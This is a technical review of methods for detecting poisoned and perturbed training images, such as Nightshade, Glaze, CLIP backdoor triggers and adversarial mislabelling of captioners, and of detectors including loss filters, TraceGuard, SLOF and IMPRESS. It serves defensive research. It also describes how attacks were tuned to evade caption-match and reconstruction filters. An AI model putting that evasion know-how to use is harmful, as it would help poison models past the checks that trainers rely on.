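The loss filter and caption matching performed equally well, each catching 47% of the Nightshade samples at a 10% false positive rate. The loss filter had higher precision (73% versus 63%), but that difference must come from the different proportions of clean and poisoned images in the two tests.

The precision formula, solved for the poisoned share $\pi$, gives the mix:

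$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} = \frac{f \cdot \text{precision}}{r\,(1-\text{precision})}$$

For the loss filter, the right-hand side is $0.10 \times 0.73 / (0.47 \times 0.27)$, or about 0.58, so roughly 37% of the test images were poisoned. The table shows the same calculation for the other results, all at a 10% false positive rate, along with the precision recalculated for a collection with 300 poisoned samples per million images.

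| Check | Kind of poison | Recall | Reported precision | Implied share of poison in the test | Precision at 300 per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Nightshade | 47% | 73% | 37% | 0.14% |
| Caption match | Nightshade | 47% | 63% | 27% | 0.14% |
| Caption match | Mislabelled pairs | 89% | 91% | 53% | 0.27% |

In the large collection, the loss filter would flag 141 poisoned samples and 99,970 clean images. A trainer who removed every flagged image would lose about a tenth of the collection and still keep more than half of the Nightshade samples. Caption matching on mislabelled pairs was the only successful test, but more than 99% of the images it flagged in this collection would still be clean.

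If the two filters' mistakes were unrelated, removing every image that either one flagged would still leave about 84 of the 300 poisoned samples, more than the 50 or so that are usually enough for the attack to work. It would also remove 19% of the clean images.

### Gradients and influence scores

A gradient measures how training on one example would change each of the model's weights. A sample that teaches the model something false might change the weights in an unusual direction, so a trainer can compute the gradient for every example and flag those that differ most from the rest. Shan and colleagues tried this on data that was 1% poisoned and caught under 32% of the poisoned samples, again at a 10% false positive rate. At those rates, at most about 3% of the flagged samples would be poisoned.

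One likely reason is that no single Nightshade sample needs to have a large effect. According to *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), an attack on a model that learns from images and text together succeeds when examples with a shared pattern are frequent enough and their gradients reinforce one another. Fifty samples that each shift the model slightly in the same direction can add up to a large change without any of them being an outlier.

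Influence functions use gradients in a more targeted way. They estimate how the loss on a chosen test example would change if the trainer removed training example $i$ from a set of $n$ and trained again:

$$\text{change in test loss} \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L_{\text{test}}^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L_i$$

The matrix $H$ describes how the gradients change as the weights change. It is far too large to compute exactly for an image generator, so practical methods approximate it. If the test examples are trusted photographs of cars, a Nightshade sample should have a negative value, because removing it would make the model better at generating cars. The trainer would have to repeat this process for every concept worth protecting.

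Research has not yet shown that this would find perturbed images. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) considers a much simpler attack on classifiers, which adds a mislabeled copy of a test example to the training data. It compares the copy's predicted effect with the effect measured by retraining the whole model.

*Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2024) found that the size of an example's gradient varies significantly with the noise level at which it is computed. Diffusion training picks noise levels at random, so one image can appear more influential than another just because it was assigned a different level. Anyone comparing gradients should therefore compute them at the same noise levels for every image.

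### Measuring loss at particular noise levels

The noise level also affects how well loss filters work. In *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?*, Styborski, Lyu and colleagues (2025) perturbed 1,000 images from a LAION collection with a method that raises the denoising loss. They then measured the loss of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the clean and perturbed versions at 21 evenly spaced noise levels. The perturbation raised the loss at low but nonzero and middle levels, and left it unchanged at zero noise and at high noise.

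The training loss at either end of the noise scale gives no information about the image. When the latent contains no noise, the model cannot predict the sampled noise, so its best estimate is zero and the loss is high for any image. At the top of the scale, the latent is pure noise, so the model only has to return its input and the loss is almost zero. Most learning therefore happens between these extremes, roughly below 600 on a scale that runs to 1,000. Perturbation programs use the same loss to guide their search, so they also put most of their signal in this range.

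Styborski and colleagues used this finding to make fine-tuning more robust, through a method called Safe-Zone Training. It also suggests a better detector. A trainer could measure the loss at a few informative noise levels and compare each result with the usual range for clean images at that level:

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \frac{L_t(x) - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

Here $T$ is the set of chosen levels, $L_t(x)$ is the loss at level $t$, and $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of that loss over clean images. Standardizing the loss at each level would keep the large, uninformative losses near zero noise from dominating the score. Nobody appears to have tested such a score on perturbed training images, so its benefit is an inference. It would probably help most when a trainer can run only a few noise draws per image, because the random part of the loss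 averages out over many draws.

*Adversarial purification with Score-based generative models* (2021) gives some support for this, using images perturbed to fool classifiers. Its detector flagged images with unusually large scores from a generative model. These scores are closely related to a denoiser's noise estimate. Attacked images usually had larger scores than natural ones, except under joint attacks, which also take the generative model into account.

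The main doubt is whether the idea would work on Glaze and Nightshade, which do not try to raise the denoising loss. Styborski and colleagues also fine-tuned models on images from an attack that moves the latent towards a target picture, as Mist's encoder mode does. Fine-tuning on clean pictures gave a similarity of 0.46 to the real objects, and both this attack and the loss-raising one cut it to 0.10. But the loss-raising attack added fine detail to the latent, while the encoder attack removed some.

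A smoother latent could well be easier to denoise. If so, some harmful images would have an unusually low loss, and a filter that removes only the images with the highest loss would keep them. Some attacks lower the loss on purpose, although the two that Styborski and colleagues tested did less harm, with similarities of 0.33 and 0.31. A trainer could flag both unusually high and unusually low losses, but this would wrongly flag more clean images.

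The best noise levels for detecting Nightshade samples may also be different. When there is little noise, the latent shows most of the picture and the denoiser probably relies less on the caption, so a conflict between a cow-like latent and the word "car" might be clearest at middle noise levels.

### New captions and adversarial mislabelling

A trainer can discard every caption and have a program write new ones. This removes any poison in the text but doesn't detect which samples were poisoned. It works well against crude mislabelling, because an image of a cow captioned "car" would get a new caption that says "cow".

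Recaptioning the images does little against Nightshade. Shan and colleagues found that the new captions often still named the poisoned concept, because the captioning program recognised it despite the perturbation. A more accurate captioner doesn't solve this, since it will more reliably caption a perturbed image of a car as "car" and recreate the harmful pair.

Automatic captions also give attackers a new target. Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*, surveyed 13 image generators. Among those released since DALL-E 3 in 2023, every one with documented training data used captions from vision-language models, which describe images in text. Wu and colleagues, some of whom also worked on Nightshade, perturbed images so that these models would describe them wrongly. For example, a perturbed photograph of a statue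 still looks like a statue to a person, but the model captions it as a cat, so the trainer's own software produces the mislabelled pair.

With a perturbation budget of 16/255, the attack fooled three open captioners in about 72% of cases on one dataset and 91% on another. It also fooled a commercial captioner from Microsoft on about 42% of images and one from Google on about 45%. Models fine-tuned on enough of these image-caption pairs generated the wrong thing. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, the failure rate for a targeted concept was 9% with no poisoned samples, 58% with 25, 82% with 50 and 95% with 125. In the main experiment, a quarter of the fine-tuning set was poisoned, so the same number of poisoned samples might have less effect in a large collection.

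Wu and colleagues then tried four filters, each at a false positive rate of 5%. Image-quality scores caught only 6% of the poisoned samples, and caption-quality scores caught only 1%. A loss filter caught 45%. That would leave about 69 of the 125 poisoned samples for each concept, enough to make the model fail more than 80% of the time by the figures above.

Caption matching caught all of the poisoned samples, as expected when, for example, a picture of a statue has a caption about a cat. The researchers then added a term to the attack that raises the CLIP similarity between the image and the false caption, and the filter's recall fell to 6%, hardly better than dropping 5% of images at random. That attacker knew which filter the trainer used, but 87% of the samples from the version for commercial captioners also got through, although that version was not designed to evade the filter. Wu and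 colleagues had optimised it against eight public CLIP-type image encoders, so it probably worked against the filter's encoder as a side effect.

Using several captioners helped somewhat. When the trainer chose at random among captions from three models, the attack produced a wrong caption 38% of the time, and the fine-tuned model still failed on 60% of prompts. A check that takes less compute might be to compare the new caption with the one that came with the image. If the original caption was "statue" and the new one is "cat", somebody should look at the image. Unlike the error in a Nightshade image, this mismatch is visible to a person.

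Asking a vision-language model whether an image looks suspicious may not work either. *Silent Branding Attack* (2025) describes poisoned images with a company's logo edited in to look natural. People reviewed 25 of these images and 25 originals, and rarely flagged the altered ones. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rejected the altered images about as often as the originals. The edits also barely changed the CLIP alignment scores. Current models may be better at spotting such edits, but a single natural-looking logo is weaker evidence of poisoning than the same logo appearing in many images.

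### Patterns across the whole dataset

Nightshade also needs many samples with the same concept in their captions, so a trainer could count how often each concept occurs and investigate any sudden rise. Shan and colleagues object that these frequencies are never stable, because they change with the news, fashions, and the countries and websites the images come from.

A rise in sample count is also harder to detect in a concept that already has many images. Adding 300 poisoned samples increases the count by 30% for a concept with 1,000 clean images, but by only 0.6% for one with 50,000. Even a correct alarm identifies only the affected concept, so the trainer would still have to find the 300 poisoned car images among all the clean ones.

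Li and colleagues make frequency more useful by combining it with other signals. Their filter, TraceGuard, passes the images and texts through existing encoders and finds each example's closest neighbours. One of its six measures takes the $k$ examples whose images are most similar to that of example $i$, here called $N(i)$, and averages the cosine similarity between their texts and its own:

$$\text{support}(i) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in N(i)} \frac{g(c_i)\cdot g(c_j)}{\|g(c_i)\|\,\|g(c_j)\|}$$

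As in the alignment score, $g$ turns a text into numbers. If an image of a statue has a caption about a cat, its neighbours are images of other statues whose captions mention statues, so the measure is low. Another measure finds the phrase in each caption that is most common in the whole collection. A third removes phrases one at a time and checks whether the caption then fits the neighbours better. TraceGuard ranks the examples by each of these measures, looks for those near the top of several rankings, and works out from the data how many to remove.

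Across 19 attack set-ups, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. In 13 of the set-ups, the attack then succeeded at most 1% of the time. In a dataset of one million images with 300 poisoned, these rates would leave about five poisoned images and remove about 54,000 clean ones. TraceGuard also failed against some attacks that Li and colleagues adapted to it, and it removed data from collections that contained no poison.

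The tests covered models that match images with text or answer questions about pictures, not image generators. The recall may not hold for Nightshade. If the image encoder still recognises a poisoned photograph as a car, the photograph's neighbours will be other cars with captions about cars, and only the repeated phrase will look unusual. In the generator's own latents, the same photograph should lie closer to images of cows.

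## Finding poisoned samples as outliers in a model's internal representation

TraceGuard compares an image's neighbours with their captions. A simpler approach uses only the distances to the neighbours. A trained model turns each image into a list of numbers, its embedding. These numbers work like coordinates, and images that the model treats as similar lie close together. A photograph of a car has many close neighbours in a large collection. An image with an odd feature that strongly affects the model may lie far from everything else, and a program can flag it without knowing what the feature is.

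### Backdoor images in CLIP's training data

In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) tested this on backdoors in CLIP, the model behind the caption-match filter. They assumed that the attacker can slip poisoned pairs into the training data but cannot control the training. The trainer does not know how many pairs are poisoned, what the trigger looks like or what the attacker wants the model to do.

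They used the 2.3 million pairs of images and captions in CC3M that they could still download. In the basic attack, they pasted a small black-and-white patch onto some images and replaced the captions with phrases such as "a photo of a banana". Only 0.01% of the pairs, about 230, had the patch. The trained model then classified 100% of test images with the patch as bananas. Attacks on ordinary image classifiers generally need to poison 1% to 10% of the data.

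To find the poisoned images, Huang and colleagues train CLIP on the whole suspect collection and use it to compute the embeddings. They then draw random batches of 2,048 pairs and measure how far each image lies from the other images and captions in its batch. Small batches save computation, and they probably help detection too. CLIP groups the images with the patch in a tight cluster, so in the full collection each would have 229 close neighbours and might look normal. In a batch that contains one of these images, the chance that all the other pairs are clean, and therefore far from it, is $0.9999^{2047}$, or about 81%.

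### The local outlier score

A large distance to the neighbours is not suspicious in itself, because rare but harmless subjects also lie in thinly populated regions. The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) therefore compares the distance around an image with the distances around its neighbours:

$$\text{SLOF}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in \text{NN}_k(q)} \frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

Here $\text{NN}_k(q)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours of image $q$, and $d_k(q)$ is the distance from $q$ to the $k$-th nearest.

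With $k = 3$, suppose a suspect image is 0.9 away from its third-nearest neighbour, and its three nearest neighbours are 0.3, 0.45 and 0.3 away from theirs. The ratios are 3, 2 and 3, so the score is their average, about 2.7. If a clean image's distance is 0.3 and its neighbours' distances are 0.3, 0.28 and 0.33, the ratios are 1, 1.07 and 0.91, and the score is 0.99. Huang and colleagues normally used $k = 16$.

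Dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO) adjusts this for how the points spread out. If points lie along a line, tripling the distance to the neighbours means a third of the density, but if they fill a plane, it means a ninth. DAO estimates the number of dimensions around each neighbour, $m_o$, and uses it as an exponent:

$$\text{DAO}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in \text{NN}_k(q)} \left(\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}\right)^{m_o}$$

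If the dimension is two everywhere, the suspect's score rises to $(9+4+9)/3$, or about 7.3, while the clean image stays at 0.99. In practice, SLOF and DAO performed almost identically when CLIP used ResNet-50, an older type of image network.

### Results for different attacks

The table gives SLOF's results on CC3M for nine attacks. AUC is the chance that a random poisoned image scores higher than a random clean one, so 50% is no better than guessing. The false positive rates are measured at the threshold that detects 95% of the poisoned images.

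| Attack | AUC, ResNet-50 | False positive rate, ResNet-50 | False positive rate, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, false captions | 99.9% | 0.25% | 23% |
| Patch, accurate captions | 97.1% | 11% | 79% |
| Photo filter | 99.6% | 0.27% | 13% |
| Slight warping | 99.9% | 0.30% | 22% |
| Faint overlaid picture | 99.9% | 0.03% | 63% |
| Faint repeating pattern | 99.7% | 0.04% | 13% |
| Three triggers, one target | 99.7% | 0.21% | 22% |
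| Three triggers, several targets | 98.7% | 4.4% | 56% |
| One image with many false captions | 99.96% | 0.06% | 5.7% |

With ResNet-50, seven of the nine false positive rates are far below 10%, the rate at which the loss and caption filters missed half of the Nightshade samples. Precision can still be low. In the basic patch attack, the filter would flag about 218 of the 230 poisoned images and 5,750 clean ones, a precision of 3.7%. But a trainer can easily discard 6,000 images out of 2.3 million.

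The attack most relevant to Nightshade used accurate captions, as Nightshade does. Huang and colleagues put the patch only on images whose captions already mentioned bananas. The false positive rate rose to 11%. On two other datasets, CC12M and RedCaps, the AUC for this attack fell from 97% to about 90%. Even so, these images were probably easier to find than Nightshade's, because they all carried the same patch.

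Detection was much worse with the vision transformer, a newer type of image network. Huang and colleagues suggest that trainers use ResNet-50 for detection and then train any model on the remaining data. On the transformer, the plain distance $d_k(q)$ often did better than SLOF, and it reduced the false positive rate for the faint overlaid picture from 63% to 0.07%.

Removing the outliers also stopped most of the attacks. Huang and colleagues dropped the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and retrained CLIP. The patch attack's success rate fell from 100% to 0%, and the version with accurate captions fell from 95% to 0%. The photo filter attack still succeeded on 9.6% of test images, and the attack with several targets on 15%. In the basic patch case, the model's accuracy on clean images fell from 17.0% to 16.2%.

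The method needs poisoned images to be rare. With the usual $k$ of 16, SLOF's AUC was 99.87% when 5% of the images had the patch, but fell to 63% at 10%, when a batch contained about 205 poisoned images. Raising $k$ to 256 extended the comparison beyond the cluster of poisoned images and brought the AUC back up to 99.99%.

Huang and colleagues also tried to defeat their own detector by adding the poisoned images' SLOF scores to CLIP's training loss, so that training would push the scores down, but detection improved slightly. This is weak evidence of robustness, because an attacker who only supplies images cannot change the training loss and would more likely adjust the pixels until each image landed among clean ones. Similarly, Li and colleagues chose not to base TraceGuard on density, because a poisoned image's neighbourhood can look normal while the image still pushes the model towards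 the attacker's goal.

### A 15-minute scan and an accidental backdoor

Scanning CC3M took about 15 minutes on four Nvidia A100 data-centre chips. Two older detectors took 4.1 and 11.2 hours. These times exclude training CLIP, which took about 100 chip-hours for each attack, or roughly a day on four chips. If scanning time grows in proportion to the number of pairs, all of LAION-5B would take about 26 days on the same hardware, compared with thousands of years for a human reviewer.

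Someone with a small fine-tuning set cannot train CLIP on it and would have to use a pretrained version. This might work less well, because the patch images became outliers in a model that had learned to connect the patch with bananas. A model that never saw the patch in training may largely ignore it.

Huang and colleagues also ranked the original CC3M images by DAO score and inspected those with the highest scores. Some were useless, such as placeholders with the words "this image is no longer available", still paired with the captions of the missing photographs. Such images help explain why removing 10% of the data reduced the model's accuracy so little.

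The list also contained pictures captioned "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". The dataset had 798 of them, about 0.03% of the total. Nobody seems to have planted them, but they appear to act as a backdoor. The researchers computed a pattern that makes CLIP match other images to the cake caption. It worked on 92% of test images with their own model and on 99% with a public model from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP. The public model was trained on CC12M, so the problem was not confined to one dataset.

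A pattern like this might exist for any caption, so they also computed two patterns for "a photo of great white shark". These worked on only 45% and 13% of images. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the search for the cake pattern started from a picture of a cake and the shark searches started from random values. Still, the scan found a group of images that probably damaged the model without any information about what to look for.

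### Why detectors built for classifiers fail here

Most earlier detectors assume a classifier, which sorts images into a fixed list of classes. *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes one well-known method, spectral signatures, which looks within each class for a subgroup with unusual internal activations. Activation clustering splits each class in two and checks whether the halves are suspiciously distinct. A web collection has no such classes, since nearly every image has its own caption. Newer methods can also depend on classes. The detector in *Activation Gradient Based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (Yuan and colleagues, 2025) has to identify the attacker's target class before it can filter that class's images.

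Spectral signatures also requires the trainer to know the poisoning rate, which determines how many images to remove. Several later methods need a set of images that the trainer knows to be clean. Some methods also rely on the poisoned samples having false labels. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), which describes an attack on the preference data used to train text-to-image models, rejects spectral signatures as a test of its poison because the attack uses correct labels.

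Huang and colleagues tried two older detectors that work without class labels. One of them, anti-backdoor learning, flags images with a low loss early in training, because classifiers tend to learn a trigger quickly. With ResNet-50, its AUC ranged from 28% to 64%, so it was sometimes much worse than guessing. One likely reason is that CLIP's loss for an image-text pair depends on which other pairs are in the batch.

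Cognitive distillation searches for the smallest part of an image that produces the same model output as the whole image. With ResNet-50, its AUC was above 95% for nine of ten attacks, but only 49%, no better than chance, for the patch attack with accurate captions.

### Following each sample's loss during training

TellTale, a program by Gao and colleagues, works without class labels or trusted clean data. It records how the loss on each sample changes during training. The method is based on the idea that a model with a backdoor learns two tasks, the ordinary one and the attacker's, and that their losses change differently over time.

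Poisoned samples had a lower loss than clean ones with a basic trigger that works on any image, but a higher loss with Narcissus, an attack that keeps the labels accurate. TellTale therefore analyzes the pattern of changes in each sample's loss during training. It discards the losses from early training, before the model's performance levels off, and uses a small neural network to compress the remaining sequence. A Fourier transform then separates this sequence into slow and fast fluctuations, and a clustering program groups similar samples. The program does not require the number of groups in advance, so it can put a clean dataset into a single group.

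| Data and attack | Poisoned share | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, patch | 1% | 99.9% | 0.17% |
| Small photographs, slight warping | 5% | 97.3% | 0.22% |
| Small photographs, Narcissus | 0.05% | 96% | 0.61% |
| Small photographs, attack designed to hide in the embeddings | 0.3% | 95.3% | 1.97% |
| Spoken commands, cough as trigger | 3% | 97.3% | 0.13% |
| Film reviews, misspelled word as trigger | 3% | 99.4% | 0.17% |
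| Faces, estimating age | 1% | 100% | 0.04% |
| Small photographs, no poison | 0% | – | 1.24% |

The Narcissus figure rests on only 25 images, because the small photographs come from CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, and 0.05% of them were poisoned. Without the Fourier step, recall in a basic test fell to 83% and the false positive rate rose to 40%. The last row of the table matters for trainers whose data is probably clean. At the false positive rate in that row, TellTale would wrongly flag about 12,400 of a million clean images. ASSET, a rival method, flagged 37% of the clean dataset used in that row.

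The age test is the closest to image generation. Estimating an age means predicting a number instead of choosing a class, and Gao and colleagues know of no earlier method that finds poisoned training samples in such tasks. A denoiser also predicts numbers, so a trainer could in principle apply TellTale to a diffusion model. The trainer would probably have to measure every image at the same few noise levels after each pass through the data, which takes extra computation. The trainer would also have to complete one training run on the suspect images before learning which to remove. This takes a lot of computation for a large model but a manageable amount for a LoRA.

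### Looking for triggers in generated images

A poisoned image generator can itself reveal that its training data was poisoned. In *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023) trained Stable Diffusion on photographs from ten classes. They had added a trigger to 10% of the photographs, drawn from nine of the classes, and changed the captions of these images to "A photo of a garbage truck".

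When Pan and colleagues asked the model for a garbage truck, 73% of the pictures contained the trigger. It appeared with the wrong object in 54% of all pictures and with a proper garbage truck in 19%, although no real garbage truck in the training data had contained the trigger. They call this trigger amplification.

If the ten classes were about the same size, roughly half of the training images with the garbage-truck caption carried the trigger, so the share rose to 73% from about 50%, rather than from 10%.

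Even so, existing detectors generally found the trigger more easily in generated pictures than in the training data. For one trigger at a 5% poisoning rate, AUC rose from 87% to 99% for the STRIP detector and from 56% to 77% for cognitive distillation. Across all tests, the gain in AUC ranged from 0.1 to 25 percentage points.

A flagged picture shows that the training data contains a trigger, but not which training images carry it, so the trainer would still have to search the data for the same pattern. Pan and colleagues also tested no poisoning rate below 1%, which is a hundred times the rate in the basic attack on CLIP.

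### Glaze and Nightshade images

Almost all of these experiments used backdoors, whose samples share a trigger or a target. No published study appears to have tried SLOF, DAO, TellTale or trigger amplification on Glazed or Nightshaded images. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* tested the detector LightShed on both kinds of image, but LightShed does not compare an image with its neighbours.

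Shan and colleagues, who created both tools, ran the closest tests. For Nightshade, they looked for outliers among the gradients and caught under a third of the poisoned samples. For Glaze, they started with 20 original works by each of four artists. A network trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled pictures, turned the works into embeddings, and a program drew a boundary around each artist's embeddings. Any new work by the same artist that fell outside the boundary counted as Glazed. This method caught under 53% of the Glazed works, with a precision under 65%. If half of the test works were Glazed, a detector at those upper limits would wrongly flag about 29% of the clean ones.

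Local outlier scores might not do much better, because Glaze and Nightshade push an image towards ordinary pictures of something else, whereas a patch adds a feature that clean images lack. A Nightshaded image of a car is probably near other cars in CLIP's embedding space and near cows in the generator's latent space, so its SLOF score could be close to 1 in both.

Other perturbed images may be easier to find. A Glazed painting whose latent has moved only halfway toward the target style could end up in a gap between the two styles. Perturbations that raise the training loss, as Anti-DreamBooth's do, shift portraits away from the "person" region in CLIP, which might leave the portraits with few close neighbours.

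A trainer could also compare an image's neighbours in CLIP with its neighbours among the generator's latents. TraceGuard already makes a similar comparison between images and texts. It finds an example's image neighbours and then their text neighbours, repeats the search in the opposite order, and checks whether both searches reach the same examples. Using latents instead of texts might expose a car image poisoned with Nightshade, though nobody appears to have tried this. One problem is that latents keep a picture's layout and colours, so even a clean car image's nearest latents may belong to unrelated pictures with a similar composition.

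None of this helps much when the training set is twenty pictures by one artist who Glazed them all. The trainer could add a few thousand clean artworks by other people for comparison, but the twenty might then stand out only because of the artist's style.

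## Detecting the perturbation itself by reconstructing the image

A trainer with twenty Glazed pictures by one artist needs a method that tests each picture on its own. Two such methods use reconstruction. The simpler one passes a picture through the image generator's own encoder and decoder and measures how much the picture changes. The other, a 2025 program called LightShed, uses a network trained to reconstruct only the perturbation, so its output for a clean picture should be nearly blank.

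### The gap between a picture and its reconstruction

The encoder and decoder of a latent diffusion model form an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. An ordinary image looks almost the same after it is rebuilt, but *IMPRESS* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2023) showed that a perturbed one often does not. Cao and colleagues ran a Monet painting through a latent diffusion model without a prompt, and the output was roughly unchanged. When they ran a copy perturbed with Glaze, the output was noticeably different from the input and closer to Glaze's target style.

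This happens because Glaze mainly alters the latent, which is the decoder's only input. A perturbed Monet still looks like a Monet to a person, but the decoder's reconstruction of it is closer to the target style.

Running a picture through the whole model is slow, because the model adds noise to the latent and then removes it in many steps. Without a prompt, those steps mostly restore the latent they started from, so Cao and colleagues left them out and used only the encoder $\mathcal{E}$ and the decoder $\mathcal{D}$. The reconstruction gap is then

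$$s(x) = \frac{1}{N}\,\big\|x - \mathcal{D}(\mathcal{E}(x))\big\|_2^2$$

Cao and colleagues used the total squared difference. Dividing it by the number of colour values, $N$, makes pictures of different sizes comparable.

For example, suppose a clean pixel of (200, 120, 60) becomes (198, 121, 60) after reconstruction. The squared differences are 4, 1 and 0, so the average is 1.7. If the perturbed version, (208, 112, 63), becomes (196, 124, 70), the squared differences are 144, 144 and 49, and the average is 112.

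IMPRESS uses the gap for cleaning. Given a perturbed image $x'$, it searches for a new image $\tilde{x}$ that the autoencoder can rebuild accurately and that still looks like $x'$:

$$\min_{\tilde{x}}\ \big\|\tilde{x} - \mathcal{D}(\mathcal{E}(\tilde{x}))\big\|_2^2 + \alpha \max\big(\mathrm{LPIPS}(\tilde{x}, x') - \Delta,\ 0\big)$$

The second term is zero if the visible change stays within a limit $\Delta$, and $\alpha$ sets how heavily the term penalizes a larger change. The search runs projected gradient descent, which perturbation programs also use.

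Cao and colleagues tested IMPRESS on their own reimplementation of Glaze. They fine-tuned models on 24 works by each artist and used a CLIP-based classifier to sort the generated pictures into 39 art genres. The right genre was among its top three predictions for 90.8% of pictures when the training works were clean, 42.5% when they were Glazed, and 87.0% when IMPRESS had cleaned the Glazed works. A second classifier, built on a diffusion model, gave 95.4%, 42.9% and 82.3%.

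### The gap as a detection score

A trainer could also compute $s(x)$ for every image and flag those above a threshold. This takes one pass through the encoder and decoder per image and needs no captions and no examples of perturbed images. Cao and colleagues did not test this, so they report no recall or false positive rate for detection.

Later measurements suggest this could work. In *Bypassing Copyright Protection in Diffusion-based Customization via Two-Stage Latent Feature Optimization*, Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared images with their reconstructions. For every protection method they tried, the difference was much larger for protected images than for clean ones, by both LPIPS and mean squared error. They describe the latent of a protected image as so corrupted that it does not accurately represent even the protected image itself.

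A useful detector also has to distinguish perturbed pictures from noisy ones. In *CAT*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) perturbed face photographs with nine protection methods at a budget of 16/255, and made noisy copies by adding random noise within the same limit. For every method, the perturbed photographs' latents were further on average from the clean photographs' latents than the noisy copies' were. This is encouraging, but the averages come from only four photographs in each of two collections, and the comparison requires the clean original, which a trainer does not have.

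Three methods try to close the gap. IMPRESS changes the image until the autoencoder can rebuild it. CAT adds small trainable layers to the autoencoder and trains them to rebuild the protected images accurately. The method by Xu and colleagues adjusts the latent until it matches the image. All three made the protections less effective, which further suggests that the gap is closely connected to the harm.

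A plausible reason is that if a latent decodes to the picture it came from, a denoiser that learns the latent should learn to generate that picture, with at most the faint perturbation added. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned a model on one image until it had memorised it, then compared the latent it generated with the one it had trained on. They found that denoisers learn distorted latents about as well as clean ones. This suggests that the denoiser learns whatever latent it receives, and that the damage occurs earlier, in the encoder.

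### What else changes the gap

Even clean pictures differ from their reconstructions because the autoencoder discards fine detail. A page of small print or a tree full of leaves probably loses more than a plain wall. A trainer who sets one threshold on reconstruction error for a whole web collection might flag many detailed clean pictures and miss perturbed cartoons.

The gap also depends on whether a picture came from a camera or an image generator. *AEROBLADE* (2024) uses the same kind of reconstruction to detect AI-generated images. A latent diffusion model's autoencoder rebuilds generated images more accurately than real ones, so AEROBLADE treats a small gap as a sign of a generated image. A clean photograph may therefore have a larger gap than a clean generated picture, and a threshold based mainly on generated pictures would wrongly flag too many photographs as perturbed.

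AEROBLADE computes the gap with autoencoders from several generators and keeps the smallest result, since any of them might have produced the image. A trainer could use two autoencoders differently, and divide the gap from the one that the perturbation probably targets by the gap from an unrelated one:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{s_{\text{target}}(x)}{s_{\text{other}}(x)}$$

Fine detail should increase both gaps, so its effect on their ratio should largely cancel out, while a perturbation optimised against one encoder should mainly increase the numerator. This inference is untested, and it would not hold if the perturbation affected both autoencoders equally.

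Someone who knows about the detector could also try to keep the gap small. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) found that three reconstruction-based detectors of generated images, including AEROBLADE, are vulnerable to adversarial changes. Cao and colleagues tried something similar with Glaze by adding the reconstruction gap to its objective, so that the program had to mislead the encoder while keeping the picture easy to rebuild. The table shows how often the CLIP-based classifier recognised the artist's genre in the generated pictures, so a lower figure means stronger protection.

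| Weight of the gap in Glaze's objective | Glazed images | Glazed images after cleaning by IMPRESS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary Glaze) | 42.5% | 87.0% |
| 1 | 42.5% | 85.6% |
| 10 | 41.0% | 84.6% |
| 40 | 40.8% | 81.9% |
| 100 | 47.1% | 85.7% |
| 1,000 | 77.1% | 82.1% |

Cao and colleagues conclude that this simple redesign does not protect images from IMPRESS. They suggest that the two objectives conflict, since one is to change what the model receives and the other is to preserve it.

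The figures are weaker evidence about detection, because they do not include the size of the remaining gap. At a weight of 40, the protection was as strong as before, but a considerable gap probably remained, because IMPRESS works by shrinking the gap and it still doubled the classifier's success rate. At 1,000, most of the protection was gone and IMPRESS had little left to improve. A detector might therefore catch the versions that still protect a style, though confirming this would require measuring the gaps.

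### The Glaze team's reply to IMPRESS

In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023), the University of Chicago team tested IMPRESS using Cao and colleagues' code. They objected that Cao and colleagues had tested it on work by famous historical painters such as Monet and Van Gogh, whose styles Stable Diffusion had already learned. A model may be able to imitate Monet without relying much on the cleaned images. When the team used works by two living artists, Karla Ortiz and Kim Van Deun, models trained on the cleaned images produced pictures with many artifacts.

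IMPRESS also did badly on smooth paintings, even those by historical artists such as Ivan Shishkin and Ivan Aivazovsky. The team suggests that the search has to be very precise to recover a smooth surface, and that small errors show up as artifacts.

They also criticise the CLIP measure. A very poor cubist picture is still cubist, so an imitation can score as successful even if no artist would accept it. The team had stopped using the measure for Glaze by October 2023. The second classifier that Cao and colleagues used probably has the same weakness, since it also identifies only the genre.

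These objections are reasonable, but the evidence for them consists of example pictures from a handful of artists, chosen by a team with an interest in Glaze's success. The objections also concern cleaning rather than detection, and the reply does not dispute that Glazed images change more than clean ones when passed through the autoencoder.

Shan and colleagues also complain that IMPRESS blurs clean artworks and removes their texture, as they found in their tests. This supports detection, because a trainer who cleaned only the flagged images would avoid most of that damage. It would also save computation, since, as Peng and colleagues point out, a trainer without an efficient detector has to clean every image.

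### How LightShed works

The reconstruction gap is an indirect sign of a perturbation. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that tries to recover the perturbation itself. The program relies on Glaze and Nightshade being available for anyone to download and run.

The researchers first made perturbed versions of clean images with the public tools. Subtracting each clean image $x$ from its perturbed version $x'$ gives the exact perturbation, $\delta = x' - x$. For the pixel in the earlier example, (208, 112, 63) minus (200, 120, 60) is (8, −8, 3).

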